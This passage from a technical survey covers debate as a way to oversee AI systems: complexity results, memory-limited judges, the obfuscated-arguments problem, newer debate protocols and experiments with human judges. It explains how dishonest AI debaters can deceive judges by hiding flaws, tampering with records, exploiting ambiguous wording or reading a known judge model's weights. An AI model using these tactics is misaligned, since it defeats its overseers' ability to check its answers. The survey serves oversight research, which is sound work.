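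The judge can't tell from a failed check who altered the record. If the judge ruled against the prover whenever a check failed, the refuter would have a reason to tamper. But each debater can keep a copy of the transcript, and the judge can accept a statement from whichever debater produces it with the hashes linking it to the root. The judge therefore doesn't need a clerk to store the transcript, as long as one honest debater has kept a copy.

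### What memory checking assumes

Hash trees don't fit the PSPACE theorem well, because the theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power, and a debater with that power could find a false statement and ten hashes that lead to the right root. This isn't a practical worry, since the usual way of finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. But the guarantee now depends on the debaters being unable to break the hash.

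Boyle and colleagues describe two constructions by Blum and colleagues. The first assumes that the adversary has limited computing power and that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a store of size n, it needs trusted memory about the size of a cryptographic key and on the order of log n queries per operation. The second makes no such assumptions, but with p bits of trusted memory it takes on the order of n/p queries. For a million-bit record and 1,000 bits of memory, that is about 1,000 queries for every read, ignoring constant factors. A judge with 20 bits would need about 50,000, which is still polynomial but not much better than going through the whole record. Naor and Rothblum later showed that doing substantially better than n/p requires one-way functions.

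Stronger cryptography can't reduce the number of queries much. Boyle and colleagues prove that if the trusted memory is much smaller than a store of size n, a checker needs on the order of log n / log log n queries per operation, or about five when n is a million (ignoring constant factors). If each read takes a constant number of queries, the number of queries per write has to grow as a fixed power of n.

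These lower bounds apply to a store whose owner keeps changing its contents. A transcript is easier to protect, because nobody rewrites a statement once a debater has made it. A judge with a secret key can attach a tag to each statement, computed from the key, the statement and its number. To check the statement later, the judge needs one tag instead of ten hashes. Notes that the judge keeps on the server and revises are harder to protect, because the server could return an old page with its old tag, which is still valid.

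A judge that gives only one verdict, at the end, can also put off the checking until then. An offline memory checker reports whether anything went wrong only after a batch of operations. According to Boyle and colleagues, such checkers can work with a constant number of queries per operation on average, without cryptographic assumptions. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues develop an offline checker that uses a secret key to maintain a short hash of a collection of items, and updating the hash takes only a few simple operations. The fingerprints that let a one-pass judge compare two lists serve a similar purpose. But if the judge waits, a losing debater could tamper with the record just to spoil the debate, and the judge would find out only after hearing all of it.

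### Why a summary can't stand in for the record

A hash root and a written summary are both much shorter than the transcript. The judge can't learn anything about the debate from the root, but can use it to check whether a statement someone produces is in the transcript. A summary is readable, but doesn't help with details its writer left out.

Suppose the prover says in statement 12 that a bridge can carry 400 tonnes, then relies on a figure of 600 in statement 900. A summary of the first hundred statements records that the prover gave a load figure and the refuter accepted it, but not the number. When the refuter complains that the figure has changed, the prover denies it. A judge who has only the summary can't tell who is right, while a judge with the full record can look up statement 12.

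Whoever wrote the summary had to decide what to keep before anyone knew that this figure would matter. A debater that can predict those decisions can put its false claims in details that summaries usually leave out. It can also misreport what it said earlier once the summary is finished.

Better writing can't solve this in general. Suppose the debaters set a million true-or-false values at random. Any summary that lets the judge recover each value with 99% reliability needs at least about 919,000 bits, so it can be at most about 8% shorter than the full list.

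Some protocols avoid the problem because they are designed so that later rounds depend on very little of what came before. In the debate about counting primes, a summary needs to contain only the range in dispute and the number claimed for it. Ordinary arguments aren't designed this way, so a summary of one may omit something that matters later.

If the judge writes the summary, it is a form of note-taking. If another person or model writes it, the judge has to trust both its accuracy and the writer's choice of what to leave out. A hash tree can confirm that a quotation in the summary is genuine, but it can't show that nothing important was left out.

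### A context window as working memory

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produce the next token. A model can write out reasoning before it answers, and each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that the length of the context window plays the same role as a computer's working memory. They define WINDOW[s(n)] as the problems that a transformer can solve with a window on the order of s(n) tokens, for a question of n bits. The number of parameters and the precision of each one stay fixed, but the model may write as much reasoning as it needs. SPACE[s(n)] contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory on the order of s(n). The theorem is

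$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \qquad \text{for } s(n)\ge n$$

The condition s(n) ≥ n means the question must fit in the window, since the model has no other way to read it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model with a small window that looks things up in a long question, whereas the logarithmic-space judges in the earlier theorems could re-read the question freely.

One half of the proof shows that a computer can simulate the transformer using memory on the order of s(n). The computer stores the last s(n) tokens, computes the next one, adds it to the list and drops the oldest.

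The other half requires a transformer to imitate a computer. Li and Wang use a Post machine, a theoretical device that stores everything in a queue. At each step it removes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back. It can do anything a computer with a tape can do by passing the tape's contents through the queue repeatedly. A sliding context window behaves like a queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. Each token encodes one symbol and the machine's current state. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out each step. It combines the symbol in the oldest token with the state in the newest, applies the machine's rule, and writes the result as a new token, while the oldest token drops out of the window.

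This is slow, because a single step of the computer can require the whole tape to go round. With 1,000 tape cells and a million steps, the transformer has to write on the order of a billion tokens. In a later paper, Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, cut the number of tokens per step to the order of

$$s(n)^{6k/K}$$

where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads multiplied by the number of layers. For two tapes and K = 6,000, this stays below 2 for any window shorter than 2⁵⁰⁰ tokens. The billion tokens then become a few million, constant factors aside.

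The visible window can understate a model's memory. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, study a transformer that runs the same layers L times for each token it writes. In their construction, both the window and the number of written tokens can be L times smaller, but the total stored internal state still grows as s(n). They assume that the question is already loaded into that state.

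### Limits on how much the model writes

By Li and Wang's theorem, a model with a polynomial context window can solve every problem in PSPACE without debaters. But it may have to write exponentially many tokens, just as an ordinary computer may need exponentially many steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can do when they write less. With polynomially many tokens of reasoning, and numerical precision that grows as log n, they can solve exactly the problems in P. Such a model has the same kind of time limit as the polynomial-time judge in the 2018 theorem, and debaters can extend what it can decide to PSPACE.

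At the same precision, a transformer that answers without writing any reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems solvable by circuits with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of layers, where some gates take a majority vote of their inputs. Even if the model writes on the order of log n tokens, it still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. Theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

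This matters less for a judge, because a circuit with a fixed number of layers can test all the clauses of the formula game at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their internal vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the question. So if the whole transcript is in the context window, some transformer could judge debates on a PSPACE-complete problem without writing any reasoning tokens.

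All of these results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Li and Wang leave open whether standard training can produce the behaviour in their efficient construction, and their tokens encode the states of a machine, not sentences in a debate. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that transformers are hard to train even on tasks for machines with a fixed number of states, although their theorem shows that suitable weights exist for inputs up to any chosen length. The theorems are therefore most useful for ruling things out, because if no transformer could do a task with a certain window, training wouldn't help.

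### Four ways to give a model a long transcript

A deployed model has a fixed window, and other software decides what to put in it. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that this software largely determines what the whole system can compute, and that many published claims about the power of transformers overlook it by letting the window or the precision grow with the input. Here is how four common arrangements compare with the judges in the theorems:

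| Arrangement | Corresponding judge | What the judge has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript is in the window | One who remembers everything | The software that loads the transcript |
| The window slides along the transcript | A one-pass judge whose memory is the window | The software that feeds in the text |
| The model uses search tools | A look-up judge | The store and the search |
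| Summaries replace older text | A one-pass judge whose memory is the window, including the summary | Whoever writes the summaries |

Many plain-language debates are short enough to fit in a current model's context window. A debate of 100 statements, each 50 tokens long, takes up 5,000 tokens. Experiments would have to test how well models use everything in a long window. In cross-examination about a circuit with a trillion gates, the circuit doesn't fit, so the judge has to look up the few values it needs.

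With a sliding window, the model can keep an old statement only by copying it forward, which takes up space that newer statements could use. Cui and colleagues analyse a version in which the software appends each token the model writes to the full text and then moves the window forward one place, so the window eventually reaches the model's own output. The whole text acts as a queue, much as the window does in Li and Wang's proof, and the system has working memory proportional to the length of the input, even though the window's size is fixed. That would be enough for the formula game, but most of this memory is outside the window, so the judge has to trust whoever stores the text.

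Cui and colleagues show that if the software instead replaces older text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the memory stays constant however long the input is. This limits the judge to the regular languages, with or without debaters. But the constant is large. A window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 16.6 million bits. Most debates between people would fit into that many times over, so for a single debate the more pressing danger is that a summary leaves out a detail the judge needs.

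Brösamle and Eckstein prove a more favourable result about summaries. If a computation needs s units of memory, including space for the question, some transformer can carry it out with a context window on the order of s by writing successive summaries. Each summary contains the complete state of the computation, so it leaves out nothing a later step needs. The transformer's size grows with the logarithm of s.

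They also trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. With summaries that kept the text in the window short, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all of their reasoning in the window failed once it got too long. Making those models bigger helped, but raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This is evidence that models can learn to work from summaries when the state of the task can be written down compactly. It is little evidence about debates, where the point in dispute may be something that seemed unimportant an hour earlier, and where one side benefits if the summary omits it.

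Search tools avoid this loss, because the full record still exists. But if the search ranks statements by relevance, a debater can phrase a misleading statement so that it comes up first, or word an awkward admission so oddly that the search misses it. Fetching statements by number avoids both tricks, and a hash tree can confirm that each statement is genuine. Cui and colleagues add that if one of the tools can run arbitrary programs, the whole system can compute anything a computer can, whatever the transformer is like. The judge then depends on those programs being correct.

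### A judge whose verdict the debaters can compute

For a given text, a transformer always calculates the same probabilities for the next token. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, randomness comes in only when the software picks a token according to those probabilities. The choice isn't random if the software always takes the most likely token or uses a fixed seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices. Such a judge has no randomness hidden from debaters who know the model's weights, settings and seed, so they can run it on any transcript they are considering and see the verdict in advance.

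The theorems already assume that the debaters know the judge's program, so they still hold if the debaters know only its weights. But if the debaters also know its random seed, a one-pass judge with logarithmic memory can decide only problems in P rather than PSPACE, as with public coins. Spot-checks of a stored transcript also fail if a debater knows, before writing it, which places the judge will read.

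The remedy is to give the judge fresh random bits from outside the model. For spot-checks, the judge can draw them in public once both debaters have finished. For fingerprints, the judge has to keep them hidden while the debaters speak, so the bits can't appear in any written reasoning the debaters can read. Reusing one secret seed for every debate isn't safe, because debaters trained against the same judge could learn from its verdicts where it tends to look.

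Fresh randomness also doesn't protect the judge from a mistake it makes almost every time. If a model accepts some invalid argument in 90% of runs, a debater with a copy of the weights can find that argument by trial and error before the debate, and it will still have about a 90% chance of working with a new seed.

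## What these protocols demand of the debaters and of each judgement

Protocols that let a judge read or remember little shift the work onto the debaters, who have to write out the computation, state it twice or encode it. The debater who is right also has to find the error, because the judge no longer looks for it. The judge makes only a few judgements, but the verdict depends on them.

### Longer debates for smaller judges

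In the table, s is the number of gates in a circuit that could decide the ordinary debate.

| Protocol | What it spares the judge | What the debaters produce |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | Reading more than about log₂ s bits | s extra bits, one per gate |
| Encoded debate, 1995 version | Reading more than a constant number of bits | At least the cube of the original length |
| Encoded debate, Drucker's version | The same | s times a power of log s |
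| Fingerprints | Remembering the values in the formula game | Each value once per clause, in two different orders |
| Spot-check at one remembered position | The same | The whole computation thousands of times over |
| Cell-by-cell debate about T steps | Remembering more than a few pointers | Up to T rounds |

The debaters can drop any round that the judge could never read, but the upper bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for a judge who reads 43 bits is still about 8.8 trillion rounds. If a model had to write out each round as a step of reasoning, at one step a second, a million steps would take 12 days and a trillion about 32,000 years.

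The refuter can easily find an error when the prover writes out the whole computation, because it can recompute every gate in about the time the prover took to write them down. Finding the error can be very hard when the prover states only totals. In the debate about counting primes, the refuter has to know which half of the range has the wrong count. It can count the primes directly when the numbers are below 16, but nobody knows a method that would finish in reasonable time for 1,000-bit numbers. The PSPACE theorem covers that case only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

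### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

Real debaters will sometimes know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In their experiments, where people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

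Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest prover claiming it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. The refuter knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number.

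Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic, which works for any false claim G. The dishonest prover picks a statement B that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. It then claims two things:

- If B, then G.
- If "if B, then G" holds, then G.

Together these two claims imply G. When G is false, exactly one of them is false, the upper one if B is true and the lower one if B is false. The refuter therefore can't tell which to dispute without settling B. The prover can defend each claim in the same way, using a new B each time. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, exactly one of which is false, and to trace it from the top the refuter has to settle 20 open questions.

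A judge might reasonably reject an argument that looked like this. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. But they could construct less conspicuous versions for all the physics questions they were studying. These versions use sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say, that are probably true if the answer is right, and that are about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.

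The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long, and a single error may invalidate them too. A dishonest refuter can therefore claim that an honest argument contains a flaw they can't locate, which is what an honest refuter would say about an obfuscated argument. Every step of the honest argument holds up when the judge examines it, but so does almost every step of the dishonest one.

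Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater can verify. Debate's complexity class then drops from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness.

### Why random checks don't help

If neither debater can find the flaw, the judge could check steps at random, but this rarely works when a long argument has only one flaw. A judge who checks 100 steps out of a million will miss it 99.99% of the time, and would have to check half the steps for an even chance of finding it.

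Encoded debates avoid this, but only for calculations whose rules are fully known. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. They point out that the PCP theorem, on which encoded debates rely, is false for computations that consult a black box.

Random checks work on arguments whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. If at least 5% of the steps must be wrong before the conclusion changes, 100 random checks miss every wrong step only about 0.6% of the time. Two of the protocols below use this property.

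### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by requiring the prover to write out every step. The task is a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. The prover carries them out in order, predicting what a person would say wherever a judgement is needed. The refuter then points to one step, and only that step goes to a person. The procedure is the same as cross-examination, except that the step is a human judgement instead of a logic gate.

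If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. The judge's time grows as l log T, where l is the length of a single question to the human.

The constant is small if people always answer a given question the same way. When their answers vary, the prover has to predict a probability instead. Suppose the task is to review research on caffeine and learning. The prover leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the refuter objects, raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

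The required accuracy depends on K, which measures how much small errors in these probabilities can add up. If each probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K times δ. With K = 1, the protocol tests the prediction to within 1/600 and requires about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. The protocol's formal version, checked in the proof assistant Lean, has different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce the number a lot. But where opinion is evenly split, just getting a standard error of 1/600 takes 90,000 answers. The number of answers grows as K², and K can be as large as T, so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

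Writing everything out may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, considers a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data that no person could check. The argument in human-checkable steps might then be as long as the training data. A natural remedy is to expand only the disputed step. If a million AI steps each expand into a million human-checkable ones, the prover writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But the refuter has to know which of the million AI steps to dispute, so the obfuscated-arguments problem returns.

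In the post's factoring example, one way for the refuter to expose a bluff is to multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the prover about the factors of the result. If the copy claims to know them and gets them wrong, the refuter can prove the error. This requires the refuter to generate problems that look just like those in the debate and to know their answers. The post shows that this is infeasible for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions.

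### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the refuter to find the flaw. It becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
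3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, which imply a new probability for the original claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
4. The prover chooses a sub-claim, and they repeat the process. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the estimates.

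Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can't gain much from the estimator's errors unless it knows where the estimator is badly wrong.

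This protocol makes an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every sub-claim and so a lot of doubt on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Changing the result would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4.

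A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable. With q steps, ρ is q. Splitting a million-step chain repeatedly in half doesn't help. The prover's reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level, and with ρ equal to 2 at each of the 20 levels, it shrinks by a factor of about a million in total. Mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

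If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, it loses even if it is right. But the estimator doesn't need stability to beat a false argument, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good answers.

The theorem guarantees an estimator that does only moderately more work than the prover. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few sub-claims. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. A corrected version of the paper appeared in July 2026 because the main theorem in an earlier preprint had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

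### A simpler protocol for stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same kind of argument without estimates. The prover lists its sub-claims and says which are true. The refuter can either show that the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims, which wins the debate, or dispute one of them.

The refuter doesn't need to know which entry is false. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers on some question support its claim, when most don't. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support are false entries, so the refuter has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If the prover claims only 50 of 99 papers, the refuter wins by pointing out that a single false entry could decide the matter.

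When every split has ρ at most 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, the refuter has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each run. About 300 runs bring the chance of missing it below 1%, whereas exploring every branch of a tree with 99 sub-claims at each split would take nearly a million checks. At ten levels, the minimum chance per run falls to about one in a million. The paper proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better, because the number of queries must grow as ρ^d for a depth of d. Another 2026 paper it discusses, by Chen and colleagues, avoids this limit by assuming that the black box's answers have a particular algebraic structure, but nobody has shown that human judgements have such a structure.

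The new guarantee also holds for each individual question. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does, while a good estimator in the 2025 protocol may have to adapt to the prover it faces.

### A judge who makes mistakes

When the judge cross-examines a circuit of a trillion gates, it reads 43 bits. The first 40 are the address of the disputed gate, and only the last three determine the verdict. If the judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, independently, it reads all 43 correctly in 65% of debates and the last three correctly in 97%.

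A misread address hurts only an honest refuter. It sends the judge to another gate, where the prover's values are probably consistent, so the lying prover wins. If the prover is honest, every gate checks out, so it doesn't matter which one the judge looks at. Software can fetch the right gate, so a human judge needn't read the address at all. Without software, the refuter could write each of the address's 40 bits three times. The judge would then take the majority for each bit and get the correct address about 99% of the time.

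Mistakes about the step itself do more damage, especially in protocols that need many runs. In 300 runs of the three-level debate, a judge who wrongly rejects a true statement 1% of the time will clear an honest prover in every run only about 5% of the time. The judge therefore has to count adverse findings rather than rule against the prover after the first one, as a perfect judge could. A liar would lose at least about one run in 40 and an honest prover one in 100, and telling them apart reliably takes more than 300 runs. At ten levels, lies turn up so rarely that mistakes made at a 1% rate would far outnumber them.

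### When repetition helps

If the mistakes are independent, repeating the judgement and taking the majority answer works well. When each judge is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three judges and 0.9% of the time with five.

Repetition makes a wrong judgement more likely when most potential judges share the same misconception. If 70% of them would get a step wrong, a majority vote of 11 gets it wrong 92% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) likewise distinguishes random noise in human answers, which enough sampling can overcome, from errors that people make consistently, which require a separate kind of robustness in the protocol. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves the case of a judge who is wrong about some set of questions as an open problem.

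A low average error rate may not protect the judge, because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. If people misjudge one step in a thousand, an honest argument of a million steps contains about 1,000 that they would wrongly reject, and the refuter needs only one of them to win. For example, many people refuse to believe that switching doors in the Monty Hall puzzle doubles the contestant's chance of winning. The prover could convince them by going through the three possible positions of the prize, but only if the protocol allows a reply.

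*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in research done by AI agents, optimisation leaves mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also warns that models with the same weights and training data may make more correlated errors than people do. Ten copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for ten human judges. People's errors aren't fully independent either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. A panel that already believes the conclusion may accept the same bad step for the same reason.

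### Judging one step on its own

Unlike a logic gate, a sentence from the middle of an argument usually doesn't come with everything needed to check it. Suppose a debater says in statement 3 that a bridge is "safe", meaning safe for cars, and argues in statement 800 that a safe bridge can carry a crane. A judge who reads only statement 800 may not notice that the meaning of "safe" has changed.

Barnes and Christiano ran into several versions of this problem. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The proposed fix for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer.

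In other debates, every claim was true but together they gave a misleading impression. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the honest debater dispute whether the claims, taken together, favour the answer. They also found that an honest debater might know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. Calling each claim 50% likely doesn't express this. Their rule is that later answers should assume the earlier ones, so the debater can say that the first claim is 50% likely and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is.

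All these repairs give the judge back some context. In the bridge example, the refuter can cite statement 3, which adds one look-up, but a step may depend on dozens of earlier definitions and assumptions. The bounds for doubly-efficient debate account for this through l, the length of a question to the human. If a person can't judge one clause of a contract without reading the whole contract, l is at least the length of the contract, and most of the saving disappears. The 2024 post gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. A few phrases in those laws gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice.

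Evidence can depend on context too. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a judge finds each one sound, but they all rely on the same faulty dataset. A judge who looks at one paper at a time may never learn that the 66 papers aren't independent evidence. The blog version of the 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that existing debate protocols have no good way to weigh correlated evidence.

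Even when a judge can assess a step without the rest of the argument, doing so may take more certainty than people have. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics as trees of claims, and less than half of each tree already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

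## Experiments with human judges

The theorems limit how much a judge can remember or read. Most experiments with people instead limit the judge's access to the material under debate. Typically, two debaters argue about a story the judge hasn't read, and the judge sees their statements and a few quotations from it. The debate is short enough to read in full, often with no time limit. These studies are therefore very weak evidence about judges who forget what they have read, though they are fairly good evidence about judges who see little of the source.

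### Free-form debates about physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of this work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team started with free-form debates, in which debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The first judges were online crowdworkers, who tended to rush. The team then switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

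The dishonest debater could usually avoid the weak point in their own case. They ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, then asked a new question to change the subject. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, each side ended up repeating its best point in slightly different words. In the theorems, the refuter can force the prover to defend a particular claim, but the honest debater had no way to do this in these free-form debates.

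The team therefore wrote rules that make debaters respond to each other's objections. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then have another 250 for objections to the other side's claims. A debater must concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the final round, using earlier rounds only for context. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most 10 minutes. When Barnes and colleagues wrote their account, they were still finding easy ways for the rules to fail.

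Dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words in the short statements. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase without necessarily making the tub overflow, or the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater couldn't reliably explain the trick in so few characters.

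Questioning a saved copy of the opponent is meant to expose this kind of trick. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination, but it differs from the circuit protocol of the same name. The questioning takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes an answer. In theory, it also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the point where an answer seemed to have shifted.

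### Ninety seconds with the whole story

The next studies used reading-comprehension questions, for which the experimenters knew the right answers. They took the questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers the entire story, but only for 90 seconds. One group saw only the story, a second also saw one to three short quotations chosen to support each answer, and a third saw the story, the quotations and an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and the released data cover almost 1,500 questions.

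Quotations helped workers choose the right answer, but adding arguments didn't help further. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had both fooled hurried readers and seemed to careful readers to be the best alternative. Workers answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this. In pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the limit made very little difference to workers who saw the arguments. In the main study, the median worker who saw arguments answered after 57 of the 90 seconds. Workers also preferred longer arguments. Every 10 extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its side, and every extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so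 this preference didn't help workers find the right answer, and a dishonest debater could exploit it.

The two arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, which left open whether rebuttals would help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each side. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32 and had up to five minutes per judgement. They could abstain, and under the milder incentive to do so they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

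### Stories the judge never sees

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result without giving judges any direct access to the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software. Judges had no time limit, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. The debaters and judges came from the same pool of 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team.

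Debate was compared with what the paper calls consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about equally accurate in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

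Accuracy alone makes consultancy look better than it was. Judges gave probabilities and earned

$$\log_2(\text{probability given to the right answer}) - 0.05 \times \text{rounds added}$$

so somebody who answered 50–50 at the start would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. The charge for extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of that, so even without it the consultancy judges would have done no better than a coin, despite being right 74% of the time. The rule punishes confident mistakes heavily, and a dishonest consultant deceived the judge 40% of the time.

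Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated this with stronger language models as debaters and more judgements. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another copy rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total, and a consultant got twice as many words per turn as a debater so that judges had the same amount to read. Over 953 judgements by 21 people, accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, although on a different set of questions.

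That 88% is close to the 89% that annotators reached on similar questions with the story in front of them. The debaters were still far from optimal. In two thirds of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. The questions were far easier than those the PSPACE theorem is about, since most people could read a story in half an hour and answer for themselves.

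### Why the results changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when the 2022 studies hadn't. Their judges could ask questions, their debates could always go on for another round, and the judges couldn't skim the story. The 2024 study by Khan and colleagues makes the first two look less important. Its human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and all its debates had a fixed length.

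That leaves the hidden story as a possible explanation, but the comparison changed too. The 2022 study compared debate with giving the judge the story and well-chosen quotations without arguments. The later studies compared it with a single advocate, who was wrong half the time, or with no help at all. So two advocates could be better than one even if their arguments add nothing to the quotations. Tests that Khan and colleagues ran with language models as judges give this some support. The models were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. In a survey of the study's human judges, 81% reported relying mostly on the quotations.

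This matters when nobody can certify the evidence. Without the quotation check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which their answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The problem doesn't arise in the theorems, because the judge can read the question, or at least the relevant bits of it, directly.

### More rounds, longer statements and missed points

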